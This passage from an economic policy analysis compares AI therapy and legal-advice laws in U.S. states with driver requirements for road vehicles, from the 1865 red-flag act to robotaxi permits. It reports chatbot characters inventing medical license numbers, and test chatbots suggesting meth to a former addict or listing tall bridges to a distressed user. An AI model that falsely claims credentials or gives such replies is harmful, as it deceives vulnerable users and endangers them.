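*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), by the economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, compares occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised pay by about 15 percent and cut employment in the occupation by about 29 percent. Customers paid more but also seemed to value the work more, which offset about 80 percent of the price increase. Workers bore most of the net loss, because higher pay did not fully cover the time and money they spent qualifying.

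Other evidence on quality is less favorable to licensing. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing improved quality in only 2 of 12 studies. Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that customers of an online marketplace for home repairs cared about prices and reviews but hardly at all about licenses. In states with stricter rules, prices were higher and customers were no more satisfied.

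Medicine provides the best evidence for licensing. When American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths fell by about 7 percent, according to the economist D. Mark Anderson and colleagues. Restrictions on people who already have substantial training seem to do less good. Kleiner and colleagues found that children's checkups cost less, and infant mortality was no higher, in states that let nurse practitioners work more independently.

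These studies compare people with more training to people with less. None compares a person with a machine, where the difference in price is far greater. Weekly therapy at $150 a session costs $650 a month, while an app might cost $15. Therapy with a person is a different product, but a license that excludes the app affects prices more than any license economists have measured.

### The Illinois therapy law

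Illinois's AI therapy law took effect in August 2025, after both chambers had passed it unanimously. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, worked on the bill with lawmakers and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) gives patient safety and "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" as reasons for the law. Yandle thought that backers of a regulation usually hide motives like job protection.

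Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* limits what licensed therapists may do with AI. They may use it to:

- schedule appointments, bill insurers and draft messages about logistics;
- keep records, including therapy notes, and find outside resources for clients;
- look for trends in anonymized data, if a professional reviews the results;
- draft treatment plans and recommendations, if the therapist reviews and approves them.

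Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, they must get the client's written consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

The provision on treatment plans requires human review, but the Act does not define how thorough that review must be. The ban on detecting emotions is stricter because human review does not make the practice lawful. The ban could cause trouble for ordinary note-taking software that summarizes a session and describes the client as anxious.

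The Act also has a drafting problem. Its list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so its limits on tools do not bind psychiatrists. Read literally, the Act also forbids psychiatrists to offer therapy at all, which was surely unintended.

For everyone else, the Act bans providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. After a hearing, IDFPR can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done. It can investigate any suspected violation, but in practice it relies on complaints.

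The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Software can use only the last exemption, because the Act defines religious counseling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people who have lived through mental illness or addiction.

### How a general chatbot stays outside the law

Suppose a woman in Chicago tells a chatbot that she hasn't slept since her divorce and feels worthless. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, an AI system that can do many kinds of tasks and wasn't built for any one of them. It comforts her, teaches her a technique from cognitive behavioral therapy and suggests that she come back tomorrow. A therapist who said the same things would be doing therapy. The company that runs the chatbot can defend itself as follows.

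1. The company does not offer therapy. It sells an assistant that also writes code and plans vacations. The Act covers services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health, and the company provides this one to answer questions of all kinds.
2. The ban on therapeutic conversations with machines binds licensed professionals, and the woman has no therapist. The Act also defines such conversations as taking place in a clinical or professional setting, and she is in her kitchen.
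3. If the chatbot's reply counts as anything under the Act, it is self-help material that is open to the public and does not claim to be therapy.
4. The regulator is unlikely to hear about it. The conversation is private, and she got what she wanted.

This defense might fail, because "improve" is a broad word and the Act bans providing therapy as well as advertising it. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. A regulator could cite that work as evidence that OpenAI provides a service meant to improve mental health. But the state would then be punishing a developer for making its product safer. No court has ruled on the question.

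If a startup put the same model behind a page headed "Your AI therapist," the same replies would be unlawful. The obvious response is to change the heading. In *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy*, the law firm Baker Botts advises developers not to market a product as "therapy" unless they mean it only for use under a licensed professional's supervision. The legislature consented to this relabeling, and one of the bill's sponsors promised that Illinoisans would keep their relaxation and calming apps.

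Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, without any company offering them a service.

### Nevada, Utah and Rhode Island

Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) lists six states with laws aimed at such chatbots, leaving out Colorado and Maine and adding Utah. The laws differ so much that any count is a little misleading. Tennessee's law forbids only advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. California's governor vetoed a similar bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

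| State | AI therapy for the public | AI in a therapist's practice | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Unlawful unless a licensed professional conducts it | Office work, records, and treatment plans that the therapist approves | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Unlawful if "specifically programmed" to give professional care | Office work and records only | $15,000; therapists face discipline by their board |
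| Rhode Island | Unlawful unless a licensed professional conducts it | May talk with an established patient who consents | None named, except for breaches of confidentiality |
| Utah | Lawful, with rules on disclosure, data and advertising | No new limits | $2,500 |

Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is the easiest of these laws for a general chatbot to satisfy, because its ban on AI therapy covers only systems specifically programmed for therapy, which a general-purpose model by definition is not. Nevada also bars companies from stating or implying that their AI can provide professional mental health care, and from knowingly programming it to make that claim. A developer could therefore violate the law if its general chatbot called itself a counselor, but probably not if the chatbot only behaved like one.

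Rhode Island's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois wording but is milder. A therapist may let AI talk with an established patient who agrees to it, and is not responsible for the vendor's algorithms. The act exempts approved research and tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The state's health office may investigate any violation, but the act sets no fine for offering AI therapy.

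Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chatbot must disclose that it is not human, and its supplier may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. The law covers any AI that holds therapist-like conversations and that "a reasonable person would believe" can help with mental health conditions. Because this test depends on what users think as well as on marketing, it could cover a general chatbot, and relabeling the product would not help its supplier much. Such a broad definition is workable in Utah because the law requires disclosure rather than banning the product. If Illinois used the same definition for its ban, it might have to forbid ChatGPT.

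Utah also gives suppliers a defense if the state accuses them of practicing without a license. According to Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, the supplier must file a safety policy and follow it, involve licensed therapists in development, and test that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a person. These conditions amount to a safety standard that a better chatbot could meet.

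### What enforcement has done so far

Illinois's law has had some effect. A therapy app called Ash blocked users in the state, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. No AI company is publicly known to have paid a fine under the law. The first fine might be small, since IDFPR's *May 2026 Enforcement Actions* (2026) includes a $250 fine for practicing dentistry without a license.

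The most prominent case relies on an older medical licensing law. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration announced a suit against Character.AI, a site where people talk with invented characters. One character had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and had given an invalid license number. The state wants a court order to stop this. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the law does not require the state to show that the character injured anyone.

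A month later a reporter tested other chatbots, and characters on five more sites gave false medical license numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be doctors in the same tests. Kindroid, one of the five companies, said that a model playing a physician makes up a plausible license number just as it would a patient's history.

A chatbot's false claim to hold a license is easy to catch, because the chatbot will probably repeat it to any inspector who asks. India's loom inspectors had to visit sheds in person, but Pennsylvania could test every popular role-playing site in an afternoon. A developer could also train or filter its model to stop inventing license numbers. White's results suggest that the largest companies already obey this part of licensing law. Enforcing it doesn't stop a chatbot from giving medical advice, as long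 as the chatbot doesn't pretend to be a doctor.

Private lawsuits could go further. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

### Who uses chatbots for therapy, and whether they help

About 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21, or 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice, according to a 2025 survey by Ryan McBain and colleagues. Illinois's share by population would be about 200,000. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people a week.

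The Illinois law did not affect most of this use, whatever it did to apps like Ash. If its purpose was to make sure that people who want therapy get it from a licensed professional, it can't have achieved much.

The evidence on whether chatbots help is promising but thin. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, participants with depression who used Therabot had improved by about 6 points on a 27-point scale, compared with fewer than 3 for those on a waiting list. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

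Other tests went badly. Illinois officials cited a chatbot that advised a fictional former addict to take "a small hit of meth to get through this week." Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) told chatbots that they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters, and some chatbots listed the bridges. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so neither the good nor the bad results describe current chatbots very well.

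The Illinois ban treats these products almost backwards. It would cover Therabot if the developers sold it to the public, because they built it for therapy and tested it in a trial. A general chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment can stay on the market.

### Software that practices law

Lawyers have used licensing rules against software for longer than therapists have. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked users questions and filled in wills and leases, ruling that it amounted to practicing law without a license. The legislature quickly exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban. In 2008 North Carolina's state bar told the document company LegalZoom to stop its service there. After years of litigation, the state adopted a rule in 2016 allowing such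 services if, among other things, a lawyer has reviewed the blank forms.

DoNotPay, an app that wrote complaint letters and contested parking tickets, advertised itself as the world's first robot lawyer. In early 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have it coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He gave up the plan after bar officials warned that he could go to jail under licensing law. The Federal Trade Commission later used consumer law to end the robot lawyer advertising, and made the company pay $193,000 because it had never tested whether the app was as good as a lawyer.

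General chatbots are now reaching the courts through people who represent themselves. Individuals may file their own motions in American courts, and many do. Rinehart overlooks this when asking what good it would do for everyone to have a superintelligent lawyer, as Meta's head Mark Zuckerberg imagines, if a human lawyer has to file the motion. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. Detectors make mistakes, but that would not explain why the share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

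The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over one such person. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer about reopening the case. He told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. According to Nippon, ChatGPT then helped her go back to court anyway. Nippon's suit was still pending in Illinois in October 2026. Illinois's 1917 ban on corporations providing legal services looks like the obvious law to use against OpenAI, but Kalish points out that Nippon sued under an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. A loss for Nippon might therefore leave open whether the 1917 ban applies to OpenAI.

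Judging by the wording alone, a general chatbot is more likely to break the rules against practicing law without a license than Illinois's therapy law. Courts usually let anyone publish general legal information but treat applying the law to one person's facts as legal practice. A chatbot applies the law in this way whenever someone describes a dispute and asks what to do. But Dela Torre represented herself, as the law allows, so her filings did not need a lawyer's signature. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid users to seek tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement, though ChatGPT still answers such questions.

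Unlike a chatbot that comforts someone at night, one that gives legal help can also cost other people money, which gives them a reason to complain. If it helps someone file motion after motion, the opponent has to pay lawyers to answer them, and that opponent may be an insurance company that can afford to sue.

### Is advice speech?

Therapy and legal advice consist almost entirely of words, so a licensing law that restricts them may conflict with the First Amendment. The courts have mostly sided with the states so far.

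Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people who were not lawyers, including a pastor in the Bronx, to help neighbors answer debt collection suits on a simple form. A federal judge allowed it in 2022. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that decision because the judge had applied too strict a test to New York's rules, and sent the case back. The North Carolina drone pilot whom the surveyors' board had stopped from selling aerial maps also argued that a licensing rule violated his right to free speech. The Fourth Circuit ruled against him in 2024, holding that the state was regulating professional conduct and affected his speech only incidentally. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that another appeals court upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a New Jersey license before consulting with its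 residents by video, because states have regulated medicine for centuries.

In 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Kaley Chiles, a licensed Colorado counselor who argued that the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors restricted what she could say to clients. She objected that Colorado allowed one view and forbade the opposite one. A state that loses a case like this can therefore still decide who may work as a therapist.

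It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. Companies will probably argue instead that users have a right to receive information, a right that does not depend on whether a machine can speak.

### Who gains and who loses

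Supporters argue that licenses guarantee some minimum of training and make a particular person answerable. A board can take away a therapist's license, and a client can sue for malpractice. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a supporter, the head of a family services agency, who argued that clinical judgment and trust are central for young people in the justice and child welfare systems. Clients also get confidentiality, since American courts generally can't force a therapist to reveal what a patient said. By contrast, in February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude.

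The safety argument depends on the quality of the machine, so it may weaken as chatbots improve. Confidentiality does not require a license, since a state can impose privacy rules directly on chatbot suppliers, as Utah does. Accountability is the hardest of these to replace. A company can pay damages, but it is unclear what revoking a chatbot's license would mean when millions of people rely on the same model.

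Opponents point to the people who would never see a professional. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. More than 120 million Americans live in areas the federal government considers short of mental health professionals. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada could deny its residents a safe and effective treatment.

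The disagreement is about what people would do without the app. Suppose 100 people with depression would use a therapy app that improves their symptoms by 5 points each, for a total of 500. The state bans it. Ten of them see a therapist instead and improve by 10 points, 60 use a general chatbot and improve by 3, and 30 do nothing. The total falls to 280, with ten people better off and ninety worse off than with the app. If 60 had gone to a therapist, the ban would have done good overall, even if the other 40 got nothing. These numbers are invented and leave out rare disasters, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicide. A few of those could outweigh everything else, but they can also happen with general chatbots, which the ban does not cover.

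### What a license can control

Licenses work best where an institution checks for one before accepting a professional's work. A pharmacy won't fill a prescription without an authorized prescriber, and an insurer won't pay for a session without a licensed provider's name on the claim. (Seven states have also required human involvement in insurers' coverage decisions.) A court won't accept a filing on behalf of a corporation unless a lawyer signs it. A machine can prepare any of these documents, but they won't be accepted without a license holder, so the state can enforce the rule without monitoring private conversations.

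Exceptions in these areas therefore tend to come from the state. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would review the first renewals in each class of drugs. Doctronic needed the state's permission because pharmacies would otherwise have refused the prescriptions, whereas a chatbot needs no permission to advise someone to drink less coffee.

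Advice has no such checkpoint, because the person who asked for it can act on it without showing it to anyone. The one exception is when they use it for something official, such as going to court, and even there individuals may sign for themselves.

Even where a signature is required, a lawyer who spends ten minutes on each AI-drafted filing can sign 48 in an eight-hour day. Judges punish lawyers who sign filings that cite invented cases, so lawyers have a reason to read carefully, but an accurate machine would need less checking. In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to pursue small unpaid debts, with human solicitors accountable for its work. Co-founder Philip Young planned to check every document himself at first and later only a sample.

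## Laws requiring a person with a road vehicle, from the red flag to the robotaxi

A person required to travel with a vehicle can attend to only one at a time, whereas a solicitor can sign for many documents that a machine drafted. In 1865 Britain required steam vehicles to have people travelling with them, and American unions want a similar rule for driverless trucks. These are crew requirements, like the rules for trains and airliners. California and some other states instead issue permits that let a company remove the driver once it has met certain conditions.

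### The walker with the red flag

Parliament wrote the Locomotives Act of 1865 for traction engines, heavy steam tractors that hauled loads along the roads and frightened horses. Each engine needed a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn people riding or driving horses, and help them pass, as Montgomery explains in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*. An owner who broke the crew rules faced a penalty of up to £10, according to Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*.

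The Act also lowered the speed limits set by the *Locomotive Act 1861*, from 10 miles an hour to 4 on the open road and from 5 to 2 in towns.

The walker did a useful job, since a frightened horse could overturn a carriage. But the Act also followed heavy lobbying by carriage operators and railways, according to Marsden (2015), in *Lord Winchelsea's red flag*. Both stood to lose business to steam vehicles on the roads.

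In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag and allowed the walker to be as little as 20 yards ahead. In 1896 it ended the walker requirement for light vehicles and set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, which regulators in England cut to 12.

Traction engines moved at little more than walking pace anyway, so the rule mainly cost their owners a man's wages. But it removed most of the benefit of having a car. If a car could cover 12 miles in an hour with one person aboard, the same trip at 4 miles an hour with a crew of three would take three hours, or nine hours of people's time in total.

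Most of the evidence on compliance comes from a few motorists in the last months of the rule. In July 1895 Evelyn Ellis drove an imported car 56 miles from Hampshire to his home near Windsor with nobody walking in front, and the police did not stop him. In October magistrates at Farnham fined John Henry Knight half a crown for driving a car he had built. Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* covers the most famous case. Arnold, a traction engine owner, was doing about 8 miles an hour when a constable stopped him in Kent. The court convicted him of speeding and of traveling without a crew of three, and fined him a shilling for the speeding. Magistrates could have fined an owner £10, so they apparently did not think the offense very serious.

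Local authorities could still insist on a flag after 1878, but the law did not fix its size. According to *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), on the local history site Worcester People and Places, the car importer Henry Hewetson had his young son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil as the flag, which made the police furious.

### Did the Act hold back British cars?

Karl Benz built his first petrol car in Germany in 1885, so the Act can have held back the British car for only about a decade. In the twenty years before that, it applied mainly to steam engines, and British firms built up a large export trade in traction engines while the Act was in force. Marsden quotes a writer who claimed that the Act "effectively stopped innovation" in powered road transport in Britain for more than 25 years, which the dates make hard to believe of cars.

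Some historians think the Act hardly mattered. Cheap coal and good steam engines gave British engineers less reason to work on petrol engines, and the British market was much smaller than the American one. These explanations are incomplete too, because French firms also had a small market and did far better in the 1890s.

The first group of British car manufacturers registered in November 1895, and its Daimler company followed two months later, while the walker was still compulsory. The rule may not have put off investors, or they may have been betting on repeal, since a bill to relax it had already come before Parliament in 1895. British firms still made fewer cars than French ones in 1913, seventeen years after the law changed. The Act almost certainly stopped people from buying cars for a few years, but it probably explains only a small part of the industry's slow start.

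### How a permit differs from a ban

If the law requires every car to have a driver, a company running robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, cannot earn an exemption, however good its software becomes. Under a permit system, the state allows driverless operation only after a company meets set conditions, and can withdraw permission if something goes wrong. The federal railroad regulator's special approvals for one-person trains work similarly.

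California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for autonomous vehicles in three stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over. It then tests them without one, and finally it can apply to deploy them commercially. The state therefore requires a person at the wheel only until the company qualifies for the second stage.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had reached the last stage when one of its robotaxis badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reported that Cruise had not disclosed the full details.

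On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, immediately and indefinitely. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists reasons including that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so its cars again needed a person inside. Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, went on carrying passengers without drivers.

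The case also exposed a weakness in permit systems, which depend on what companies report. The DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped its driverless service in other states within days, and General Motors ended its funding in December 2024.

### California's rules in 2026

Until this year, California did not allow automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds on its roads even for tests with a driver aboard. On April 28, 2026, the DMV lifted that ban and tightened its rules for all driverless vehicles. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

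- a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, in each of the two test stages, and submit a structured argument that the vehicle is safe;
- police can send the manufacturer a notice when its vehicle breaks a traffic law;
- companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and order their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes;
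- the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it operates, without suspending the whole permit.

Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's utilities commission, whose rules did not change, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

In August the DMV gave the first heavy truck permits to Aurora and Kodiak, and Kodiak began tests around its office in Mountain View. A safety driver must stay at the wheel, and the trucks must keep off roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less unless they are on a direct route, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Ten trucks that each cover 500 miles a day would need 100 days for each of the two test stages. Driverless freight is therefore unlikely in California before well into 2027, unless the state counts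 miles that companies have driven elsewhere.

A court could also invalidate the permits. On August 5 the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, asked a state judge to strike down the rules. The union's argument is mostly procedural. It says the DMV failed to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users.

### Bills, vetoes and one rule in force

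| Place | Human-driver rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 and 2024 | A person aboard every self-driving vehicle over about 10,000 pounds | Both bills vetoed |
| Colorado, 2025 and 2026 | A licensed truck driver aboard every self-driving commercial vehicle | Both bills vetoed |
| Kentucky | A licensed driver aboard fully autonomous vehicles over 62,000 pounds | In force from July 2024, with an end date of July 31, 2026 |
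| Alabama, 2026 | A person aboard trucks with oversized or overweight loads | Passed by the state Senate; with the House in April |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | A person aboard every self-driving vehicle | Proposed |

Legislators passed the vetoed driverless-truck bills by wide margins. In California, 105 legislators voted for the 2023 bill and six voted against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* reports that Colorado's 2025 bill passed 55 to 9 in the House and 27 to 8 in the Senate.

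Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, argued that California should leave the matter to the DMV. He noted that 35 jurisdictions already allowed tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them. The bill would have let trucks drive themselves with a person aboard, so his veto kept a stricter rule in place, the existing ban on trucks driving themselves at all. The dispute was over what would replace that ban, which lasted another 19 months.

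The fate of a third California bill, on driverless deliveries to homes and shops, is unclear. Bloomberg Government counted a measure on delivery vehicles among the vetoes of 2025, but *Assembly Bill 33 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (2-Year)* (2025), a summary by the California Air Resources Board, listed the bill as carried over to 2026.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed the state's second bill in May 2026 because he thought it would keep out technology that could make the roads safer, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. He had offered to accept a rule limited to cases such as oversized loads, school buses and hazardous cargo, according to the Miami Herald, but the sponsors did not agree. An earlier version of the bill would have bypassed him by putting the question to voters.

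Kentucky adopted a rule requiring a person aboard driverless trucks, which the General Assembly wrote to expire after two years. In May, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) told Colorado senators that no state that authorizes driverless vehicles requires a person to stay aboard, apparently overlooking Kentucky's rule, which was still in force. Few driverless trucks would have been running in Kentucky even without the rule, so it is poor evidence of what such a limit costs.

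Unions have done better at stopping laws than at passing them. *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that by May 2026 labor groups had blocked bills favorable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states. Blocking such a bill can have much the same effect as a ban in a state whose traffic law assumes a human driver. New York requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reported that Waymo could test eight cars in New York City only with an operator present.

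Uber has also pushed for laws that require ride networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, partly to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

Congress had not passed a law on driverless vehicles by July 2026, and its members' proposals conflict. The America Drives Act would let trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard and no remote driver, according to FreightWaves' *Fong bill*. *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025), posted by Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, reported that Senator Josh Hawley planned a bill to require a human driver. The federal trucking regulator reads its existing safety rules as not requiring a person in the truck, and the Trump administration is rewriting car safety standards so that companies can sell cars with no steering wheel or pedals.

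### Jobs, shortages and idle trucks

The unions cite both safety and jobs. The Teamsters (2026) quoted a Colorado driver who said the region's mountain roads were hard enough already and that driverless trucks threatened thousands of livelihoods. In 2023 California's labor federation said a quarter of a million jobs in the state were at stake, according to Fortune (2023). In 2026 the Teamsters put the number at about 400,000, according to Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026). California has only about 200,000 heavy-truck drivers, so the larger figure must include delivery drivers or jobs that depend on trucking.

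The companies reply that human error causes most of the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, and that trucking was short of 78,000 drivers. The shortage is partly due to pay and conditions, since many carriers lose drivers soon after hiring them. The industry association also cites a federally funded study that found automating long-haul trucking would add 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year across the economy. Even if that is right, the gains would mostly go to people other than truck drivers.

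The association slightly exaggerates when it says a human-driver rule would "effectively prohibit" driverless trucking. In May 2025 Aurora put an observer back in the cabs of its driverless trucks in Texas at a truck manufacturer's request, and the service continued. But the requirement removes most of the reason to buy a driverless truck. A driver's pay and benefits cost about a dollar a mile, and federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel in a shift. If the same limit applied to a person who only monitors, a truck at 55 miles an hour would cover about 600 miles a day. With nobody aboard, it could run for 20 hours and cover 1,100. The rule would therefore cost trucking companies the revenue from those extra miles as well as the wage it protects.

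### What the crash data can show

Waymo publishes the best evidence on the safety of driverless cars. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company estimated that they had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes, and about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Human drivers would have had several hundred injury crashes, so chance can't explain the difference.

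Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, 127 million miles would bring 1.5 deaths on average, with about a one-in-five chance of none. A company would need to drive 250 million miles without a death before the chance of doing so by luck fell to one in twenty.

The injury figures have other limits. Waymo chooses where its cars operate and maintains them well, while the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars. Sober taxi drivers would be a tougher comparison group. Many small crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many there are.

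The data show even less about trucks, because cars on city streets drove nearly all these miles. An 80,000-pound truck takes much longer to stop than a car and does more damage in a crash. In Colorado it would also have to descend long, steep grades.

Federal crash records don't fill the gap. Rep. Kevin Mullin's office counts more than 3,000 crashes in them between 2021 and mid-2025, but these include cars with driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. Companies don't have to report mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from these counts. Mullin's bill would require them to report it, as California's new rules do. It would also cover unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles, which are among the most common complaints about robotaxis but don't appear in crash figures.

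### Easy to police, harder to justify

A human-driver rule would be much easier to enforce than India's ban on weaving certain cloth on power looms. Driverless vehicles are registered, belong to a handful of companies, and operate on public roads, where a police officer can see an empty driver's seat from the next lane. Union drivers on the same roads would be glad to report one. Colorado's bills would have fined a company $1,000 for a first offense and $2,000 for a second. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) would have doubled the fine for each later offense, reaching $512,000 for the tenth.

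Trucking work also could not easily move out of state to escape such a rule, because freight bound for Denver has to be delivered there. A truck crossing Colorado could pick up a driver at the state line, as trains once picked up extra men to cross Arkansas. Testing and engineering jobs can move, though, and Kodiak had to test its trucks outside its home state for years.

The safety argument for requiring a human driver will probably weaken with time. A permit system produces evidence on whether a vehicle is safe without a driver. If the evidence is bad, the state can keep the driver aboard, as it did with Cruise, and if it is good, the safety reason for the driver disappears. A fixed human-driver rule would stay in force even then, and it would also prevent the driverless miles that could settle the question. The Teamsters have said they will fight any driverless vehicle bill that lacks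 a human operator requirement, with no exception for vehicles that prove safe, so their case for the driver seems to rest largely on protecting jobs.

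## What separates the limits that held from those that failed

Most task limits do well on some of the four tests and badly on others. A rule requiring a driver in every truck, for example, would be easy to police but could keep safer driverless trucks off the road. Of the eight cases, only the rule requiring two pilots in an airliner clearly does well on all four.

| Limit | Compliance | Purpose | Side effects | Duration |
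|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon loom and gig mill bans | Low: both machines stayed in use | Failed: guild weavers lost the ribbon trade | Large: ribbon work moved to Basel | About 60 years and over 250 |
| India's handloom reservation | Unknown: inspectors find few breaches | Partial at best: jobs fell by almost half | Moderate: plain cloth costs more | 76 years, still in force |
| Self-service pumps and checkouts | High: nearly all stations obeyed | Mixed: attendants kept jobs, but stores closed checkouts | Small for gasoline: about 4 cents a gallon | 77 years in New Jersey, one for checkouts |
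| Train and cockpit crews | High: colleagues notice a missing person | Good for pilots, unproven for trains | Small in the air, larger when diesels carried firemen | Decades, while crews shrank |
| Dockworkers' agreements | High: the union can stop work | Good for income, poor for jobs | Large: work moved inland | 20 years for the packing rule, over 60 for the royalty |
| Hollywood contracts | Unknown: most disputes stay private | Too early to judge | Unknown | Three years so far |
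| Licenses for therapy and law | High for titles, low for advice | Poor: general chatbots carry on | Moderate: a specialist app left Illinois | About a century for licenses, one year for AI rules |
| Walkers and drivers on the road | Uneven: motorists skipped the walker, and Cruise misreported a crash | Partial: the walker protected horses | Moderate: the flag put off car buyers | 31 years for the walker |

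The gig mill ban lasted longer than any other limit, but clothiers ignored it for much of that time. Shipping lines largely obeyed their contracts, but most of New York's dock jobs still disappeared. The scores also depend on whose interests count. A towel buyer would rate India's reservation lower than a weaver would.

### Breaches that somebody sees and minds

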